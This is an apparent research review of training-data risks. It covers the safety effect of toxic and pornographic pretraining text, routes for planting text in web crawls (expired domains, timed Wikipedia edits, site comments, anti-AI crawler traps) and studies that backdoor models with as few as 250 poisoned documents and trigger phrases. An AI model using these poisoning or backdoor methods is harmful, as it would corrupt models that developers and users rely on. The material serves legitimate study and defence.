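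Fluent promotional text may do more harm to a model's factual knowledge. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that look like good text to be harmful, because a model trained on enough pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France would learn that it is. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in astronomy, biology, genetics and world religions, and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. But affiliate marketers have little reason to lie about those subjects. For a question such as which dehumidifier is best, false pages could easily outnumber honest ones.

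## Does pornographic and toxic text make models less safe?

Toxic text in pretraining makes a model write more toxic text, but removing all of it may not make the finished model safer. In one experiment, a model trained only on text rated harmless later complied with harmful requests somewhat more often than a model trained on raw web text. No published experiment appears to test pornographic spam, and there are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to it.

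In these studies, "toxic" usually describes text that a classifier scores as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. A model can be unsafe in three ways. It can produce toxic text without being asked to, which researchers usually test by giving the model the start of a passage and scoring what it writes next. It can comply with a harmful request. And it can lose its safety training when someone trains it further, even on harmless data. A single change to the training data can make a model safer in one of these ways and less safe in another.

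### Filtering and recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, described a trade-off that later studies have tried to avoid. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 without the documents above a chosen toxicity score. Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic, but it also made them worse at recognizing toxic text, even after further training on that task. The models that recognized it best were trained on data with the least toxic documents removed instead. The study did not test compliance or resistance to later training.

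Scores on unrelated questions also fell, by 2.0% on average when the toxicity filter removed 24% of the text. Longpre and colleagues note that having less training text may be the reason, but it can't be the only one, because a quality filter that removed 27% raised the same scores by 1.2%. The toxic documents also scored higher for quality than the less toxic ones. In the Pile, books had more profanity and sex than other sources.

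Quality filtering also made toxic output more common, so a cleaner-looking training set is not necessarily a safer one.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%. They mainly measured toxic output. They also ran one test of compliance, but did not test resistance to later training.

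Their explanation for why exposure might help starts with how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

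Here each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical language. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and giving the model more examples of them reduced the overlap.

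The larger models showed a similar but modest effect. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that combine information from earlier tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none. But more heads had especially accurate classifiers, which matters because the group's steering method uses only the best 30 heads, shifting their activity away from toxicity as the model writes.

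The table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10%. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of opening passages, and the scores measure the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The loss figures are for ordinary web text. In preference training, a model is given pairs of answers and learns to favor the better one.

| Method | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
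|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic. With every treatment in the table, it was less toxic.

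Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model (loss 2.85) produced much less toxic text on ToxiGen than the other model did with strong steering (2.88), but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts. The preference training results are more convincing, since both models ended with nearly the same loss.

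When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered model trained without it.

To test compliance, Li and colleagues attacked both models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model obey a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the model trained without 4chan data and 82% for the model trained with it. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Some attacks on the 4chan model may also have failed because strong steering had damaged its language.

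### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested adapting harmful web text for training instead of removing it or leaving it unchanged. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. One version contained only text with a score of 0. Another added moderately harmful text (scores 1 to 3) that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context. For the worst text, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a related request, and then essays on why such requests are wrong.

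All the models had the same safety training, after which they rarely complied with harmful requests. The group then fine-tuned them on harmless grade-school math problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after the math training, and its average score on nine tests of ordinary ability before that training.

| Pretraining text | Compliance (%) | Ordinary ability (%) |
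|---|---|---|
| Raw | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmless only | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Harmless and rewritten | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 | not given |
| The same, with refusals and moral essays | 20.0 | 42.9 |

The rewritten text, refusals and essays together halved compliance while barely reducing average ability, though the score on math problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

Surprisingly, training only on harmless text made compliance more common. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to harmful text because its training data contained none. But the gap is only five points, and it may depend on the source of the text. Their web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, so the filter probably removed sober discussion of terrible things as well as abusive text. For example, one of the pages they rewrote was about postcards of a 1920 lynching.

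They also labeled harmful passages in some models' pretraining data by scattering a warning token through them. As these models wrote answers, a search method considered several continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the warning token. This reduced compliance after the math training to about 8%. When the group introduced the token only during the later safety training, compliance was about 30%.

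### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of text but varied when they first appeared in training. All the models trained on 600 billion tokens. Some trained on the mixture with rewritten text and refusals from the start. The others began with harmless text only and switched to that mixture after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

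With ordinary text generation, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest before safety training, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After the math training, switching at 20% worked best. With the search method that avoids the warning token, switching immediately worked best, except against attacks that use optimized strings of characters, where switching later protected the model better.

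The model that switched immediately scored 37.2% for average ability, and the one that never switched scored 36.1%. On trivia questions they scored 12.7% and 6.0%, respectively, which suggests that removing harmful text had also removed facts. The 2025 study found no such effect. Its model trained on harmless text scored 34.6% on trivia, compared with 35.2% for the model trained on raw text.

Sam and colleagues' results favor rewriting harmful text over deleting it. They did not include a model trained on raw text, so the results don't show whether deleting harmful text is worse than leaving it unchanged. The models that switched earlier were also trained on more rewritten text and refusals, but quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because the models trained on the most were not always the safest.

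*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) examined the end of pretraining instead. A partly trained model was given 500 million more tokens of either ordinary web text or harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques. After identical safety training, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Later preference training on general-purpose answers, which was not meant to weaken safety, reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24.0 in the version trained on harmful scenarios.

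The critiques protected the model only if they came at the end of training. The benefit also nearly vanished when the critiques amounted to just a few hundredths of a percent of the preceding training data, so a developer of a large model would need far more than 500 million tokens of critiques.

### The argument for removing harmful text

The argument for removing pornographic and toxic text from training data has four premises: models imitate their training data, safety training suppresses bad behavior without erasing it, a model never trained on harmful text has no such behavior to suppress, and removing the text has few downsides.

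There is good evidence that models imitate their training data. Adding 10% 4chan data raised the untreated model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31 to 46. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in image generators. When the share of unsafe training images rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% on prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the training data.

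Safety training is fragile, since a few math problems undid much of it in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The model trained only on harmless text lost its safety training too, so harmful text in the training data is not the only reason that models lose their safety training.

That result also counts against the idea that a model never exposed to harmful text has no harmful behavior to suppress. The idea works better for knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model became as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Medicine consists largely of facts that a model can't guess, but a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)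 also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about how models behave. Its method finds the individual training tokens that promote toxic output and keeps the model from learning from them. The resulting models have no internal direction for toxicity. If Li and colleagues are right, though, this also removes the direction a developer would use to steer the model away from toxic output.

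Removing toxic text hurts a model's performance more when it removes more good text along with the bad. The effect on average ability was negligible in *Safety Pretraining*, but the loss was noticeable when Longpre and colleagues removed a quarter of their data.

### The argument for keeping a labeled share

The opposing argument is that a model must be trained on harmful text to recognize it, that recognizing it makes the model easier to control, and that labeling the text stops the model from imitating it. The argument also assumes that the developer controls how people use the model.

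The 4chan experiments and the earlier filtering experiments both support the claim about recognition, although the improvement inside the 4chan models was small.

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering training data makes models easier to control. Preference training worked much better on the model trained on 4chan, but Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. These results could both be right, because a model may be able to refuse a medical question just by detecting the topic, while avoiding a subtle insult requires recognizing what makes it insulting.

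Labeling has produced some of the largest improvements, but nobody has isolated its effect. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes an early version that marks training text as toxic or non-toxic and later prompts the model with the non-toxic label. When Li and colleagues tested this, the model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the score of their untreated model with no 4chan, and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, almost the same as that model. The 8% compliance in *Safety Pretraining* came from a model that also had rewritten text, refusals, essays and a special search method. There is no test of labeled harmful text without these additions, which would settle the matter.

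The assumption about control fails for models whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads one can turn off steering or the search method, leaving a model trained on more abusive text. The argument is stronger for a model available only through its developer's own service.

On this evidence, a developer should rewrite harmful text that contains useful information and add examples of refusals, at least for small models like these. Adding good examples may also matter more than deleting bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text improved a model's behavior, and that this approach does not obviously require special filtering of the other training data.

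### Is pornographic spam different?

A 4chan thread contains opinions, arguments and many ways of insulting people, while a page of pornographic spam may list hundreds of video titles and repeat the phrase "domestic premium content". A model trained on such spam would learn to follow one of these phrases with another, but would be unlikely to produce them in unrelated text. Toxicity tests such as ToxiGen, which is mainly about insults to groups of people, might not detect the phrases anyway.

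Advertising seems even less likely to make a model comply with harmful requests, because advertisements contain no requests, answers or instructions. In the "brain rot" study, models complied more often after extra training on popular Twitter posts, but they had already learned to follow instructions before that training. Most spam enters during pretraining, before any safety training.

The benefits of exposure would probably be smaller too. A model trained on thousands of copies of a slogan might represent that slogan very clearly without learning much about sexual abuse or harassment. A content moderator would also learn more from a small, varied set of examples than from many copies of one.

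The proportions of such text in real training data also differ greatly from those in the experiments. Adult content dominates the raw Chinese crawl but makes up only about 0.1% of the counted tokens in the cleanest Chinese training sets, whereas the smallest share of 4chan text tested was 5%. The units differ, but an effect measured at 5% or 10% is weak evidence about the effect of the traces of spam left after good filtering.

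Removing spam also does less harm to the training data. Much of the toxic text in the 2023 experiments was well written and probably useful, while a list of pornographic video titles contains few facts worth rewriting. The argument for removal is therefore stronger for pornographic spam than for toxic text in general, provided that the filter doesn't also delete sex education. Labeling would not avoid this problem because it relies on the same imperfect classifiers, and a mislabeled health page could teach the model to avoid the subject.

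A developer can decide whether to filter pornography separately from whether to filter other toxic text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that filtering by web address may effectively reduce pornography without directly addressing other toxic text.

### Sexual text by itself, and languages other than English

No language-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the amount of sexual text in pretraining while keeping everything else the same. Such a study is needed because a category's share of the data does not reliably predict its effect. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for about a fifth of the increase in unsafe output at the lowest dose tested at full scale.

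The closest studies test changes made after pretraining. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) reports that cleaning the data used for safety training made a model significantly safer on adult content. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) includes examples in which steering removed sexual content from a model's output. Neither result shows how the model would have behaved with less pornography in its pretraining text.

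No experiment appears to have varied the share of toxic pretraining text in a language other than English, either. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) covers seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but tests fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Developers already filter other languages without this evidence. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, including Chinese. The Chinese classifier was trained partly on comments labeled for sexual toxicity, which may not resemble spam pages. A fixed 5% also doesn't adjust for how much toxic text each language has. If 10% of documents in one language and 1% in another were toxic, even a perfect classifier would leave half of the toxic documents in the first and delete four harmless documents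 for every toxic one in the second.

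## Can planted text get into training data by the same routes?

People can get planted text into training data by the same routes as spam, and a small amount is already there. In a 2026 simulation, text planted in web page comments would have entered the training set from about 0.13% of all crawled pages. Common Crawl has also stored pages of nonsense and deliberate errors that anti-AI tools generate for crawlers, and at least one such page is in FineWeb. Filters remove much of this text because of its form, but none of the pipelines that researchers tested checks whether a text is true.

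Planted text can also reach users without entering a training set. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames the error partly on Reddit users who post misinformation for AI systems to pick up. The false answer came from live search, so it is weak evidence about what is in training data.

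### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The best-known early demonstration concerned images. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and developers who use it download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M for $60.

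Domains on a list can expire before the list is even released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests but served no images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

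They also searched for signs that someone had already done this. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one domain whose new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement. This was ordinary spam, but it reached the dataset by the route an attacker would have used. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M.

Six datasets now publish a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Checking hashes stops the attack but also discards many good images. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online, only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, because sites often resize or recompress their pictures.

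Text collections built from Common Crawl don't have this weakness, because the archive stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys an expired domain can't alter an old snapshot, so their text can get in only if the next crawl visits the site. But Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl is harder to protect in other ways, because it has no trusted earlier version of each page to compare with and nobody reviews the changes.

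Wikipedia's reviewers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot taken before the repair keeps the vandalized version permanently. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed edits to be copied before reviewers undid them. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

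Nobody is likely to reach these rates, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any repairs made in that time, which they estimated would catch 90% of bad edits.

Wikipedia's share of training data has also shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used to train Olmo 3. Shares of words and documents aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who wants to influence a modern model has much more text to target outside Wikipedia than in it.

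### Text posted in comments

Many websites let visitors post comments, and spammers have used them for links for decades. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by researchers at the University of Washington, estimates how often planted comments would reach a training set. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

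The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. Without posting anything on live websites, they replaced the comments in their own copies of these pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

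| Step | Share that passes (%) | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4 | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9 | 24,400 |
| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8 | 7,040 |
| English only | 40.4 | 2,840 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1 | 1,340 |

The three filtering steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. This leaves 0.13% of crawled pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

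The researchers compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. If the filters kept one crawled page in ten, the 1,340 pages would make up 1.3% of the finished set. The comparison therefore understates how much text this route could carry if an attacker could use all of it.

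In practice, an attacker could use only part of the estimated 0.13%, because many sites require an account and others have closed their comments or delete spam. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. Applying that share lowers the estimate to 0.03%. This correction is rough because the separate count must come from a different sample. It includes more than twice as many pages with comments as the main sample has pages of any kind.

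The simulation also leaves out moderation. Each planted comment replaced one that the site's owner had already allowed to stay, but a moderator might have deleted the planted comment before the crawler arrived. An attacker also wouldn't know which pages the next crawl would visit.

The estimate is probably too low for English pages. The language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, regardless of what the comments contained. If English pages otherwise survive at the same rate as other pages, an English page with a planted comment has about two and a half times the average chance of surviving.

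The researchers warn that languages with little text online may be more exposed, since the same number of planted pages would make up a larger share of the data. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because their pipeline was English-only. They also used only one pipeline, and stricter or looser filters would give different results.

Filtering kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers consider insignificant. A short comment, like a gambling footer, is usually kept or removed with the rest of its page. The planted text was fluent, though, and a comment that repeats a slogan fifty times might survive less often.

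### Why display advertising doesn't get through

Buying advertising space on thousands of other people's pages does not appear to be an easier way to get text into Common Crawl. The same researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

The slots are empty because automated advertising puts only a short program in the page, which requests an advertisement when a visitor's browser runs it. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so the advertisement never loads.

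Some other crawlers do run such programs, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% of all slots held the advertisement in an embedded document that the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none came from advertisers. The text was either stray code or topic links that Google displays when it has no advertisement to show.

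This result covers only advertisements that a network places automatically. The researchers excluded sponsored articles, affiliate links and anything else that a site's owner adds to the page. A crawler collects that material as ordinary text, as it does injected spam, so promotional text is common in web crawls even though banner advertisements are missing.

### Planted claims after rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether planted text survives this rewriting, the University of Washington group took pages that had passed every filter and added one of four kinds of text to each. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

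| Planted text | Pages | Still present after rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | 65.3 |
| Trigger phrase for a backdoor that produces harmful answers | 300 | 6.7 |
| Random characters | 257 | 1.2 |
| Question repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0 |

Rewriting removed nearly all the crude strings but kept about two thirds of the claims. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so a model that paraphrases well will keep false claims as well as true ones.

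Only 6.7% of the backdoor pages kept the trigger phrase after rewriting, but 70% kept the content of the harmful answer. Rewriting would therefore probably break most of the backdoors while leaving harmful text in the training data.

If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, planted claims would remain on about 0.09% of crawled pages instead of 0.13%. The researchers did not test ordinary spam. Keyword stuffing is also a form of repetition, so rewriting might remove much of it. But a claim that a certain casino is the best could easily survive rewriting.

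### Traps for AI crawlers

People can plant text on someone else's site by posting comments. Opponents of AI have also built tools that let site owners generate text for crawlers on their own sites.

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, creates an endless maze of pages that link only to one another. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that the developer of Nepenthes wanted to waste AI companies' time and computing power. The text on these pages comes from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones. The sentences look normal at a glance but make no sense. A self-described head of an AI company said such traps were easy to avoid, and the developer replied that server logs had recorded millions of visits, including some from Google.

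Poison Fountain, launched around the start of 2026, is intended to poison training data. Website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it, and it returns code and prose that contain deliberate mistakes. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Nepenthes is harder to classify as deliberate poisoning because its main purpose is to waste a crawler's resources, but its developer also welcomed the idea of AI companies collecting the nonsense it produces.

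Commercial crawlers collect generated pages in large numbers. Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, describes a made-up company's website, for which a program can assemble billions of pages from prewritten pieces. The site served a billion requests in five months. Silvers attributes 248 million of them to Alibaba, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 97 million to Tencent, 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 33 million to Meta.

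We can tell from these numbers that the crawlers either didn't detect that the site was worthless or didn't stop when they should have, but not whether any company trained a model on the pages. A developer could discard the whole site by its address, and outsiders can't see whether anyone did.

### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

Common Crawl publishes what it stores, so outsiders can check it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the output of such tools from the web to a finished training set. (This group, from the German research center CISPA, is not the one that audited Chinese web text.) They searched Reddit for public addresses where someone had said a tool was running, found eight, and looked for pages from those addresses in the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026.

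| Source | Times stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The total leaves out two websites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, because nobody had disclosed them in the Reddit posts. They supplied 4,353 more documents, almost eight times as many as all the other sites combined. Even with these included, generated pages make up fewer than one in a million pages in the six snapshots.

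All of the stored pages came from sites run by the tools' developers. One of the five addresses with no stored output was an independent installation of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The project's Reddit community isn't evidence of wide use either, since the developer wrote more than half of the posts. In January, Landymore questioned how widely people would adopt the tool, and there is little sign so far that many have.

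Zhang and colleagues then looked for the pages in FineWeb, which covers crawls up to June 2025. Only Nepenthes was old enough to be in it. Two of the crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and the group found one of them among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. When the group ran stored Nepenthes pages through a copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, which predicts about one page out of 36. The result fits that prediction, but a single page is weak confirmation.

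Text from Poison Fountain would be harder to find in a training set. The service generates new text for every request, and each mistake that human reviewers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 responses, so searching a training set for known passages wouldn't reveal other copies. A low count of planted documents may partly reflect this difficulty, since the search covered only announced addresses.

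### Faulty code that passes as real

The strongest evidence that filters miss mistakes comes from code. Three members of the CISPA group reviewed 164 samples of Poison Fountain code and found defects in 66.5% of them. Some samples called functions that don't exist, and others did the opposite of what they should. One saved an empty value when it had real data and tried to save the data when there was none.

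The group ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub and 95.3% of The Stack, a published collection of source code. Of the reviewed samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering.

An automatic check for missing components wouldn't have helped. The group found references to unavailable components in 3.0% of Poison Fountain's files and 10.0% of the real ones, so filtering out files that failed the check would remove a larger share of the real files.

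The reviewers didn't check real code for the same defects, and human programmers make mistakes too, so the excess of errors is smaller than 66.5%. StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach such a collection only if someone uploaded it to a repository. At least one tool uploads it automatically, but the group didn't measure how much of its output is in circulation.

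### Do filters recognize false text?

The results for ordinary text depend heavily on the pipeline. The group ran several kinds of real and generated text through copies of three pipelines. The table shows the percentage that each pipeline kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
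| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Published FineWeb text | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

DCLM-Baseline kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but this is weak evidence that it detects planted text, because it also kept only 0.2% of the raw crawl and 1.2% of text that had already passed FineWeb's filters. The pipeline kept the nonsense from Nepenthes at a higher rate than any of the real text.

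FineWeb's filters removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, nearly all of it through a rule that most words must contain a letter. Again, the text's errors were not the reason. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of symbols and numbers, so the same rule rejects genuine manuals. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as documentation, compared with 0.3% of genuine documentation.

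The raw crawl is a misleading baseline because most of it is not in English. Among English pages from the crawl, 33.2% passed FineWeb's filters and 46.8% passed C4's. Poison Fountain's text passed FineWeb's filters much less often than these pages did, and C4's slightly more often.

Filters that test only form can still catch nonsense. Nepenthes' text passed FineWeb's filters about a fifth as often as real English pages did. A perplexity filter, which none of the three pipelines includes, passed only about 1% of the Nepenthes pages. But Poison Fountain's false text had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's text (31 against 42), so the same filter would favor it over the real text.

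A trained quality classifier has the same weakness. DCLM-Baseline's classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Earlier steps removed most of the planted text, but without them the classifier would have kept a larger share of it than of the real pages.

Of the 55 distinct generated pages that Common Crawl had stored from the blogger's trap, 38 passed FineWeb's filters and 35 passed C4's. This is a small sample from one site, but it means that the low rates for Nepenthes don't apply to every trap.

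The group also tested poisoned texts from three earlier studies, each paired with a clean version. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. So the finding doesn't depend on Poison Fountain alone.

In 16 Reddit threads about these tools, users expected filters to remove the output, and in 11 they expected it to survive. Both predictions were partly right.

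### Checking facts or checking sources

A developer could ask a language model to check a page for mistakes before training on it. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best model's agreement with their verdicts was only 0.57. The models had the most trouble with errors that require reading a whole document, such as broken logic. The test included small models like GPT-5.4 mini but none of the strongest available in late 2026. Those might do much better, but running one on billions of pages would be expensive.

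Checking where text comes from requires less computation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that extraction programs could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare snapshots to find text that visitors have added recently. Separating comments from articles would also remove a lot of comment spam, whatever its purpose. However, it would remove useful discussion too, and it wouldn't affect spam or planted text in the body of a hacked page.

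A blocklist would have stopped everything in the CISPA group's main count, because people had announced all three addresses on Reddit, but it would not stop an attacker who kept the address secret.

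## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

In the best-known experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to make language models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. More complicated behavior seems to need much more text, and the training that turns a model into an assistant removes some planted behaviors but not others. No published experiment appears to test whether ordinary spam makes poisoning easier.

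The researchers added the text directly to their own training sets, so these results apply to text that has already got past the filters. Most planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, the trigger.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. That is 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and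 ran every setup three times.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from GPT-4o's vocabulary. A typical document would have contained two or three of that vocabulary's Chinese spam phrases by chance. Gibberish is harmless, and the group could measure the model's output of it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

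"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. Planting 250 documents led to a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

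The result held for a different behavior, switching from English to German. The group continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more of them when each batch contained many, perhaps because the model was then adjusted fewer times in response to them.

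Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched languages in over 80% of tests after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The figure of 250 is specific to this experimental design. The behaviors were simple, the largest model was small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not give the gibberish models the later training that commercial models get.

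### Triggers in trillions of tokens

Commercial developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which might dilute the poison. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested triggers under more realistic conditions, training French-English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted harmless triggers so that other researchers could study them. One sequence of three Latin words was meant to switch the output from English to French, and another to German. The training data included 25,600 samples for each trigger, and each sample was used once.

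| Parameters | Switched to French (%) | Switched to German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| 8 billion | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| 24 billion | 99.3 | 99.0 |

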